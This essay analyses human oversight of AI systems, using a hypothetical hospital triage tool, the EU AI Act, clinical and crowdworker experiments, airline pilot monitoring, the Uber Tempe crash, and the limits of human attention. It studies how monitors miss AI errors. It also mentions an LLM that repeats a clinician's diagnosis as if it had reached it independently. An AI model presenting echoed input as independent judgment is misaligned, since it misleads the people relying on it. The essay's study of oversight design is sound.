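Part of this dispute is about words. Manheim and Homewood would say that the supervisor controls the tool when she stops it, while Baum and Laux would call the same act an overseer's intervention. Both would want her trained, alert and able to reach the switch, so the hospital's staffing would be the same. The wording matters mainly when a law uses it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to halt a system, so a hospital couldn't rely on yearly audits alone and leave stopping the tool to someone who isn't an overseer.

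Green uses "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment of decision, so his move to "institutional oversight" is also less drastic than it sounds. He doesn't want to remove the judge or the radiologist. When a council approves a purchase, it decides whether there should be a system at all, which is not oversight in the sense of monitoring a system in use. An agency could owe the public such a decision whatever anyone calls it.

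Other differences would change whom the hospital appoints. If the supervisor is well prepared, watches the queue and can correct it, she meets Baum's and Laux's requirements for an overseer of the queue. Green would also ask the hospital to show that people in her position catch dangerous changes, and somebody would need the authority to reject the tool if they don't. Laux, who distrusts incentives, would favour a reviewer who doesn't answer to the managers who bought the tool. A small clinic might struggle to pay for either the evidence or the independent reviewer.

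The institutional view is strongest on who should answer for the arrangement. It gives less guidance on what should happen when the tool sends an unconscious patient's scan to the bottom of the queue at three in the morning. Even an excellent committee won't see that happen, but it can make sure that someone who can see it is awake, trained and not responsible for four other screens.

### The five people and their managers

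Laux would class the radiologist as a first-degree overseer, and Manheim and Homewood would treat her as part of the hospital's control over the reports. Green would call her judgement human oversight but would not let the hospital rely on it without evidence. At two hundred signatures a day, that evidence would probably be unfavourable.

Under Laux's scheme, the shift supervisor is a second-degree overseer because she corrects the queue after the tool has changed it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, she actively oversees the queue and controls it when she intervenes, and the hospital needs her under either description.

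The safety officer comes closest to what Laux, and also Manheim and Homewood, mean by an overseer, because she reviews what has happened and can have it corrected. But if she works under the department head, she may be reluctant to report that his threshold is causing missed bleeds. She should be able to report to someone above him, much as Gaube and colleagues let one layer of oversight alert another.

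The engineer exercises control by building limits into the tool, and the department head did the same by setting the threshold. Laux would recognise that both can influence later outputs, but would decide case by case whether developers count as overseers. On Green's view, the department head's more important task is to justify the use of the tool if he chose it. He can't also approve the justification. None of the five is in a position to do that, so the hospital has to appoint someone else, preferably a person with no stake in the tool's success.

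## Whether the person who decides can also oversee

At night the hospital has one radiologist on duty, who signs the reports the tool drafts. If she can also oversee the tool, the reports have an overseer at every hour. Otherwise, the hospital must pay a second person to check on the tool or accept that nobody oversees the reports until the safety officer's weekly review. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement, in which one person is both a necessary part of a process and its overseer, role duality.

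### What the AI Act assumes about overseers

The wording of Article 14 favours letting the radiologist both decide and oversee. Point (b) of its fourth paragraph, on automation bias, singles out systems that supply recommendations, and the obvious person to warn is the one who decides whether to follow them. Point (d) requires that overseers be able to disregard an output, which a radiologist does when she ignores a draft and writes her own report.

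Someone who wants the roles kept apart can reply that a supervisor who reviews recommendations may also trust them too much, and that an outsider can reverse an output, the power mentioned in point (d). The fifth paragraph's two-person check on biometric identifications is harder to reconcile with separate roles, because the oversight measures themselves must ensure that both people approve. The two people also need the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires of overseers. But one person's approval isn't enough, since each of the two must verify the match separately.

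The text therefore allows a hospital to assign oversight to the radiologist. Her signature alone doesn't count as oversight, because the fourth paragraph applies to people who have been given the task. Gaube and colleagues also hold that oversight must be explicitly assigned. A hospital that never asked its radiologist to monitor the tool therefore can't claim afterwards that she was overseeing it.

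### Two jobs with different aims

The first argument for separating the two jobs is that they can reward different choices. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness in the software that assesses them. Suppose she suspects that the software marks down people who took time off to raise children, and her only remedy is to interview some applicants it ranked lower. As an overseer she should invite them, but as a recruiter she should leave them out because they are weaker on paper. She may resolve the conflict by deciding that the software is fair.

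Her two aims conflict only because she has no other remedy. If the company let her get the ranking corrected, she could pursue both. So an employer can sometimes remove a role conflict by giving one person more power instead of hiring a second.

The radiologist's duties are mostly compatible, since a missed bleed makes for a bad report and endangers the patient. They conflict when she has to decide about the tool itself. If she stops it at two in the morning, she must write every remaining report from scratch while patients wait. If she reports that it has been missing bleeds, she also reveals that she signed some of the faulty drafts. A separate overseer would have neither reason to hesitate, but she might stop the tool too quickly because she wouldn't have to do the extra work.

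### Judgment shaped by the tool

Someone who sees the machine's answer first may also judge the case differently, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending and then notices mainly the facts that fit it. A draft that reports no bleeding could likewise lead the radiologist to look for signs that the scan is clear. One proposed remedy is to withhold the output until she has formed her own judgment.

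That remedy works only if she can form a judgment without the tool. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary from hybrid judgment. In the complementary case, the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means, and the system only adds information. In the hybrid case, the judgment could not have had the same content without the system, because the person perceives or reasons through what the system represents. The difference is one of degree, and it doesn't depend on whether the person is in the loop or on it:

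| | Complementary judgment | Hybrid judgment |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning | A surgeon operates through a display that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones on what she sees |
| On the loop | An operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when her own assessment calls for it | A clinician oversees an intensive-care warning system that has changed how she recognises a patient in danger |

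The radiologist's judgment is complementary if she can read the scan herself. Anchoring on the draft may still distort her judgment, but hiding the draft for a minute would help. Removing the surgeon's display would also remove the bias, but the surgeon could not make a judgment without it.

Moving the overseer outside the process probably improves the odds of an independent judgment but doesn't guarantee one. The intensive-care clinician is a switch, since patients' alerts go out without her, yet she has learned to see danger much as the system does. If the system misses some kind of decline, she may miss it too. The hospital's shift supervisor could end up in the same position after three years of watching the tool reorder the queue. Baum and Laux note that this kind of entanglement is more common among people in the loop, who work more closely with the system.

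### One person in two roles

Baum and Laux accept these difficulties but still allow one person to hold both roles, as long as the roles remain distinct. Their example is the driver of an autonomous car. She is a gate for the choice of destination, because the car cannot go there until she sets it, and a switch for the driving, because she can take over if the driving system malfunctions.

The driver can both decide and oversee more easily than the radiologist can. Choosing a destination gives the driver no stake in whether the car brakes properly, and she can watch the road without reviewing her own choice. The radiologist's two roles concern the same reports, so when she oversees the drafting tool, part of the evidence is her own record of catching or missing its mistakes.

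When the only plausible overseer is already in the loop, one of the two remedies Baum and Laux offer is an independent layer of oversight above her. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. The radiologist could be the real-time overseer, while someone who signs no reports, such as the safety officer, handles systemic oversight and would be well placed to notice that the tool misses bleeds in elderly patients. The safety officer wouldn't help tonight's patient, who would still depend on the radiologist to both decide and oversee.

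A second layer of oversight can also weaken the first. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. The radiologist might read a draft less carefully if she thinks the safety officer will catch what she misses. The hospital would have to tell each of them which errors she is responsible for catching.

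The other remedy is to design the system to reveal disagreement. Software could compare the radiologist's judgments with an independent benchmark and show her where they differ. For example, it could tell her that she has accepted 200 drafts in a row while her colleagues correct one in ten. This takes few resources and works during the shift, but it requires a benchmark that doesn't share the tool's faults. If her colleagues also trust the tool too much, she will take false reassurance from their correction rate. Baum and Laux themselves say that neither remedy removes the tension.

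### Green and Chen's experiments

If anchoring is the main problem, people should do better when they judge a case before seeing the machine's answer. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in 2019, after an earlier experiment on how people use risk scores.

For the earlier one, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online. Each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. About half also saw a statistical tool's estimate. Each prediction earned a score:

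score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Participants estimated the probability that a defendant would violate the terms of release. A perfect prediction scored 1, and a guess of 50% always scored 0.75. People averaged 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, but the tool alone averaged 0.807, so participants would have done better by copying it. Those who felt more confident did worse, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. When the tool estimated a higher risk than unaided people did, it influenced predictions about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white defendants.

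The second experiment, described in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 participants who judged defendants and 732 who judged loan applicants. Each participant saw 40 cases under one of six conditions. In one condition, participants made a prediction, saw the tool's estimate, and then predicted again.

| Average score | Defendants | Loan applicants |
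|---|---|---|
| Person without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person shown the tool's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person who judges first, then sees the estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People got their best results in both settings when they made their own judgment before seeing the tool's estimate. Judging first also reduced the racial gap in the tool's influence when the tool pointed to a higher risk, from 0.38 to 0.07 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the tool and 1 means adopting its estimate. Explaining the tool's estimates did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the estimates alone, and telling people the true outcome after each case made them less accurate.

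Yet people who judged first were no better at recognising when the tool was wrong. In both settings, they tended to rate its accuracy higher when it had performed worse, and they didn't rely on it more in the cases it predicted well. Their predictions improved on average, which is a decent result for a decision-maker but a poor one for an overseer, who needs to know which outputs to stop.

Another finding suggests that people who judge first are less independent of the tool than they seem. The first predictions of people in this group, made before they saw the estimate for that case, were already better than those of people who never saw the tool, at 0.772 against 0.750 for defendants. Green and Chen think the tool had trained them. That is useful if the tool is right, but they may also have learned its mistakes.

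These experiments are old, and the participants weren't professionals. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* objects that people recruited online lack the training and professional norms that guide a judge, so their behaviour may reveal little about courts. Green and Chen acknowledge this limit. The tool was also more accurate than most participants, so deferring to it was sensible, whereas a radiologist may have information that her tool lacks.

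### Trials with doctors

Recent trials have tested professionals with much more capable systems. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers to the same cases with and without a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. When the advice came with a source that seemed to support it, the rate at which physicians adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the rate at which they resisted incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

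Both changes come from the same increase in trust, but the first improves decisions while the second weakens oversight. If the model is usually right, the hospital's decisions become more accurate on average, but the hospital is less protected against the model's errors. An administrator who looked only at overall accuracy would think the physicians had become better overseers.

Explanations from the tool may not restore that protection. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

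A trial with pathologists is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI assistance turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in only 32 observations, or 0.6%. Twelve of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. These figures are low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. If all twelve harms came from those 120, the AI's errors caused harm one time in ten. Even so, the pathologists did far better than the physicians did when a citation supported bad advice, though the tasks and measures differ too much to compare directly.

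Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and scored their reasoning on difficult cases based on real patients. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%, those who judged before seeing the AI's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups wasn't statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

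This is evidence against a rule that people should always judge first, at least if the aim is a good answer. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the researchers scored the quality of whole answers and did not separately measure how often doctors caught the AI's errors. The AI alone scored as well as either group, so following it closely was again a good strategy.

The same trial revealed a problem with using AI as an independent check on the doctor. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse each case by itself before considering the doctor's view. But according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a later analysis of 58 cases found that the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3% when the AI did. *Clinician input steers AI toward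 accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a clinician's diagnosis as if it had reached it independently. A hospital that wants software to show where it disagrees with a radiologist should therefore keep the radiologist's opinion out of the software's input.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed such trials and found that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommend that future trials prioritize measures of safety and error. Judging oversight requires these measures, because a decision-maker can do well on average while rarely catching the tool's mistakes.

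### The pilot who watches the other pilot

A person who both signs a report and monitors the tool has to divide their attention between the two tasks. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on machines in aviation, medicine and the military to how people allocate attention. Airlines address this by assigning much of the monitoring to a second person.

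On a flight with two pilots, one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring compares the path, the speed and the autopilot's settings with the plan, calls out deviations, and takes control if the other pilot doesn't respond. This pilot usually also handles the radio and reads the checklists. Pilots commonly swap roles between flights, which helps each keep the skill needed to judge the other's work.

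Airlines train the two pilots as a crew. In a simulator they face equipment failures and practise standard callouts, such as announcing that the speed is too low. They also learn to challenge each other, because the monitoring pilot may be the junior of the two, and a first officer who notices the captain's mistake has to be willing to mention it.

A separate monitor can still fail to catch an error in time. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and struck the seawall before the runway. Three passengers died. The pilot flying, a captain who was new to the 777, believed that the automatic throttle was maintaining the speed. The pilot monitoring reacted too late. He was also the captain's instructor, and an instructor may have a reason to wait and see whether a trainee finds his own mistake. A monitor needs to see both what the first person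 is doing and what the machine is doing. On Air France Flight 447, the pilots' control sticks were not mechanically linked, so one pilot could not feel that the other was holding the nose up.

The monitoring pilot also takes part in some decisions. Airline procedures typically require him to confirm certain critical actions, such as shutting down an engine, before his colleague carries them out. This partial separation of flying and monitoring suggests that the hospital needn't choose between complete separation and none.

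A hospital could copy much of this. One radiologist would sign while another read a sample of the scans without the drafts, tracked how often the first made corrections, and had the authority to stop the tool. They would swap roles the next day. The second radiologist would be harder to afford than a second pilot, whose salary is spread over a planeload of passengers and who shares the work of the flight. Accident reports can't establish how much the hospital would gain, because they describe the deviations that monitoring pilots missed, and most of the ones they caught never led to an accident.

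### What would show that separation helps

None of the trials described above compared a person who decides and oversees with a separate overseer. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing different designs for human oversight to see which best meets the legal requirements. A fair experiment on separation would need at least three groups, all working with the same tool and the same scans, with a known number of wrong drafts among them:

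- One radiologist signs the reports and oversees the tool.
- One radiologist signs, and a second only oversees.
- Two radiologists share the signing, and both oversee.

The third group is needed to tell whether an improvement comes from separating the roles or only from adding a second person. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that the lone radiologist catches 24 of them while the separated pair catches 32. If the pair with shared duties also catches 32, the improvement came from the second person, and separating the roles added nothing. If the pair with shared duties catches only 26, separation probably helped. A real trial would have to repeat the comparison with many radiologists to rule out chance.

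The separated pair would also have to catch more errors without stopping many more correct drafts, since an overseer could catch every error by rejecting every draft. The experimenters should control whether each person reads the draft or the scan first. Otherwise a separate overseer might do better only because she read the scan first, which the signing radiologist could do as well.

The experiment should also test for faults that appear across many cases, such as a tool that begins to miss bleeds in elderly patients halfway through. The radiologist who signs might be as good as anyone at catching a single wrong draft but slower to conclude that the tool itself is faulty, because she would have to look beyond the patient in front of her and question her own earlier signatures. If so, the hospital could keep one radiologist on duty at night to oversee individual drafts and have someone who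 doesn't sign them look for wider faults.

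## Whether a person who is not paying attention is overseeing

A second person assigned to watch the hospital's tool protects patients only while she is watching it. Suppose the shift supervisor spends twenty minutes of a quiet night on her phone. She has the training, the live screen and the authority to reorder the queue, and she could look up at any time. Whether she is overseeing the queue during those twenty minutes depends on what the monitoring requirement means.

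### Able to watch, or watching

Baum and Laux's definition, taken literally, requires only that the supervisor could monitor the queue consciously, so she is still the overseer while she looks at her phone, though a poor one. The stricter reading requires her to actually be monitoring it, so the queue has no overseer during that time.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, comes close to the literal reading when it describes a human who is "empowered and positioned to monitor the system in a substantive way" (EDPS, 2025). Gaube and colleagues instead define oversight as an activity that requires people to monitor the system and intervene, and they describe monitoring as ongoing observation. By that description, the supervisor isn't monitoring the system while she is on her phone, however good her screen is.

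These definitions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about who holds a post and the other is about what that person does. A lifeguard asleep in his chair is still the lifeguard, but he is not guarding the swimmers.

The choice of reading affects whether someone counts as overseeing when they are prepared and well placed but looking elsewhere, like the operator of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

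### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, struck Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The official accident report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

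The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself around a mapped route of 11.2 miles. Its operator had to watch the road and the driving system, hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course on which trainees practised looking out for pedestrians, including those crossing outside a crosswalk.

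Uber banned operators from using their phones. On this trip the operator placed her own phone at the bottom of the centre console and streamed a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

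| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve onto a straight stretch | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Is looking down |
| About 1 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
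| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for a second in emergencies, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software didn't warn the operator during that second, and Uber expected her to have seen the danger herself.

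The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

### Whose failure it was

The operator had everything that Baum and Laux require except monitoring. She knew the route and the system's limits. The street was lit, and she had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. She could take control by braking or steering, and had done so earlier in the trip, three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. On the literal reading, the car had an overseer who neglected her job, while on the stricter reading it had no overseer for about a third of the time it was moving.

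According to the accident report, her phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered the public road. Her attention therefore didn't simply wear out over the 19 minutes for which the car had just driven itself without interruption, though people sometimes explain her inattention that way. Her 73 completed laps may have taught her that looking away was usually safe. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. Both descriptions can be true, since someone who has learned to trust a machine may then decide to watch television.

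The NTSB gave the vehicle operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing failures by Uber, including poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then combined the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have spotted Herzberg, or might have discouraged the operator from watching a television show.

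Uber also had a camera pointing at each operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it had evidence of the problem before the crash. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of this operator.

Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

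The operator could have watched the road, and her choice not to is the main reason nobody braked in time. Uber is responsible for making one person's attention the last protection for pedestrians, even though it knew its operators sometimes used their phones. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, monitored their attentiveness in real time, left Volvo's braking system on and limited its cars to 25 mph.

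### The ironies of automation

Uber's reliance on its operator is an example of a problem engineers had known about for decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), her first irony is that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves the person with the situations its designers could not handle.

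Those situations are hard to enter suddenly. Bainbridge described operators who arrived in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has minimal information to act on. In the extreme case of Herzberg's death, the operator looked up about a second before the impact.

People also have difficulty staying attentive. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, quotes a passage in which she drew on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She concluded that people can't do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely abnormalities. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody then has to notice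 when the alarm stops working.

Uber required its operators to take a break after at most four and a half hours of sustained driving, and recommended one every two and a half hours. Both intervals are far longer than half an hour, but that figure doesn't apply directly to a city street, where traffic lights, cyclists and other cars give an operator plenty to look at. The hospital's queue is also fairly busy, but in both jobs the machine seldom makes an error.

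The rarity of failures matters even when the screen is busy. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at detecting the failures of systems that failed less often. It also cites evidence of complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". Making a tool more reliable may therefore make its overseer worse at detecting its failures, although the tool and overseer together can still be safer than before.

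A hospital that moves someone out of the process to make her a more independent overseer may also make it harder for her to pay attention. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer outside the process must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. The radiologist has to open each scan to do her job properly, whereas the supervisor can go a whole shift without doing anything.

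### Misses and false alarms

Even an alert overseer misses some errors and objects to some correct outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect her results. Discrimination is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before she acts.

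In the standard version of the theory, wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two overlap. If both follow a bell curve of the same width, discrimination is the distance between their averages:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs flagged)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If the supervisor lowers her threshold, she will catch more errors but also flag more correct outputs.

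Suppose the tool makes 1,000 changes to the queue, 20 of them wrong, and the supervisor catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct changes. She makes 63 interventions, of which 14 are right. If the manufacturer improves the tool so that it makes only two errors in 1,000 changes, and her two rates stay the same, she makes about 51 interventions and fewer than 3% are right.

Her colleagues will probably complain, and she may start to doubt herself. Suppose she raises her threshold until she flags only 0.5% of the correct changes. Her discrimination is the same as before:

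- d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.17, allowing for rounding
- z(new share caught) = 2.17 + z(0.005) = 2.17 − 2.58 = −0.41
- new share caught = 34%

| | Errors caught | Correct changes flagged | Interventions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, original threshold | 14 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 22% |
| 2 errors, original threshold | 1.4 of 2 | 50 of 998 | under 3% |
| 2 errors, higher threshold | 0.7 of 2 | 5 of 998 | 12% |

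The supervisor now misses about two in three errors, though she is no less attentive or skilled than before. Patients are still safer, because she misses between one and two errors per 1,000 changes, down from six. But the hospital should no longer assume that she catches 70% of the tool's errors. If an update made the tool worse again, she would catch only about a third of the new errors until she noticed and lowered her threshold.

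If the supervisor instead kept her original threshold but looked away half the time, she would catch 35% of the errors and flag 2.5% of the correct changes. She would catch almost the same share of errors as the cautious supervisor but raise five times as many false alarms. A manager who saw only the catch rate couldn't tell inattention from caution.

Better evidence would let the supervisor catch more errors without raising more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a person's ability to tell errors from correct work as growing with the square root of the precision of the evidence. This precision comes from baseline information, the person's skill applied over repeated inspections, and any automated checker. To catch 70% of errors again while flagging only 0.5% of correct changes, the supervisor would need evidence about twice as precise.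 An automated checker could provide the extra precision, but if it failed, she would have only her own skill and the baseline information.

Some recent measurements are worse than the invented figures. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. At the overall rates, someone checking 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, would make about 107 objections, of which about nine would be right.

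The experts in *EduPanel* had to say how far they agreed with the outputs, so they presumably missed many errors because the errors were hard to see rather than because they weren't paying attention. They also rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so the results are better evidence about noticing errors than about intervening. Even if a hospital kept its supervisor fully attentive, it would still have to find out which errors she can recognise.

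### Oversight as a job

Employers can make it easier or harder to pay attention by how they design the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

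Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for undeserved points there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing enjoyable tests might keep an overseer attentive, but it reduces risk only if the AI's serious errors happen to be in those tests.

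The participants also wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and talk to other overseers. The researchers combined these wishes with SMART, a model in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves relationships, and makes tolerable demands. They produced a framework of twelve considerations for designers. The workshops show what people wanted after a short exercise, which may not be what would keep them attentive for a year.

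Faas and colleagues spent three months following eight tutors who read an AI learning assistant's conversations. The tutors found the task mostly tolerable and had enough autonomy, but they disliked how repetitive it was. Being able to filter the conversations made it more stimulating. Faas and colleagues call poor work design "itself a failure mode of oversight", and they expect repetitiveness to recur as people review more AI activity.

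The claim is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes once the work became more interesting. Eight people are also too few for statistical tests, as the researchers acknowledge. And a design that makes work pleasant can leave gaps. If the hospital let its supervisor choose which changes to inspect, she might avoid the dull ones, where the tool could be failing just as often. The hospital could instead let her choose some of the changes and select others at random.

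### Approving and interrupting AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, so the people who use them face the same problem, though they may not think of themselves as overseers. A programmer who lets an agent edit files can approve each step, which may become routine, or let the agent run and watch for anything that looks wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains. In 68% of them, the agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. An agent that stopped after every ten steps of a 400-step task would interrupt its user 40 times, and the user might read the first few requests far more carefully than the last.

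A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user is careless, just as it doesn't for a loan officer who relies on an accurate score. Likewise, a user who seldom interrupts may trust the agent for good reasons or may have stepped away. Telling these apart requires knowing which steps were wrong and what the user did about them.

Designers can also reduce how much attention a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system was presumably better at directing people to the work that needed checking. A company that compared only accuracy without human help would miss that the first system needs 96 more reviews per 1,000 tasks, which would tire its reviewers more.

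### Posts that nobody can hold attentively

Some jobs make it impossible for a normal person to stay attentive, such as the uneventful watch over a fleet of vehicles that Sterz and colleagues imagine. A job like this doesn't meet Baum and Laux's definition on either reading, so it may not be an oversight post at all.

Requiring attention has a practical advantage. If a job counted as oversight whenever it came with a screen and a stop button, a company could assign one person to fifty autonomous vehicles and, after an accident, blame her for not concentrating. Under the stricter standard, the company would have to show that ordinary trained people can do the job for as long as it asks them to.

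Attention comes in degrees, though, so a supervisor may be able to do part of the job. One who stops paying attention for half the night may still catch a third of the dangerous changes. She might be able to stay attentive for an hour but not for eight. If a hospital decided she wasn't overseeing and sent her home without replacing her, patients would be worse off. It should keep her there, stop treating her as an adequate safeguard and change the job.

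The conclusion also doesn't excuse every lapse. A few people might stay alert in a job where almost everyone else would stop paying attention, but an employer can't count on hiring them. Someone may also neglect a job that most people could do. In the Tempe case, Uber designed the job badly for human attention, and the operator also did it badly. The NTSB's evidence on complacency suggests that many people would eventually have watched the road less closely than Uber's rules required, but it doesn't suggest that she couldn't avoid streaming a television show.

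How much attention a post requires depends on how quickly harm follows the first sign of trouble. An overseer doesn't have to stare at the screen continuously if:

longest time between looks + time to understand and act < time from first sign to harm

In Tempe, the operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, while an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Only near-continuous attention would have been enough. The hospital's queue allows longer gaps. Suppose a patient comes to harm twenty minutes after the tool wrongly moves their scan down, and the supervisor needs five minutes to check the case and correct the order. She could look at the queue every ten minutes and use her phone in between. The twenty minutes on her phone would be too long, so she would not be overseeing the queue during that time, even though she was on duty.

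The hospital could therefore make the supervisor's job easier to do well without finding someone more vigilant. It could use a chime to prompt her every ten minutes, give her other work between checks, or have two people alternate. It could also make the tool wait before moving an unconscious patient's scan down the queue, so that she has longer to notice. Each of these changes would require less concentration from her than watching the screen all night.

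## Whether maintenance, audit and limits set in advance are oversight

The engineer, the safety officer and the department head never watch the queue, so helping them concentrate would not make them overseers. They can count as overseers only through the work they do before or after the tool handles a scan.

Researchers disagree most visibly about whether an engineer's work counts as oversight. Sterz and colleagues exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions from oversight. Yet they list adjusting parameters "to improve results", which is a large part of an engineer's job, among the ways an overseer can influence a system. Gaube and colleagues include retraining and redesign among an overseer's interventions. One of their overseers is a system designer who watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance, and eventually retrains the model.

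### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a seminar held in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law gives them reason to. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, an overseer can be part of the process and can act after an output has taken effect.

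The framework's real-time, systemic and compliance layers differ in how an overseer can intervene. Real-time overseers can halt or change a single output before it does harm. Systemic overseers can change the system, the task, the people or the organisation to prevent future harm. A compliance officer can order retraining, for example in response to patients' reports.

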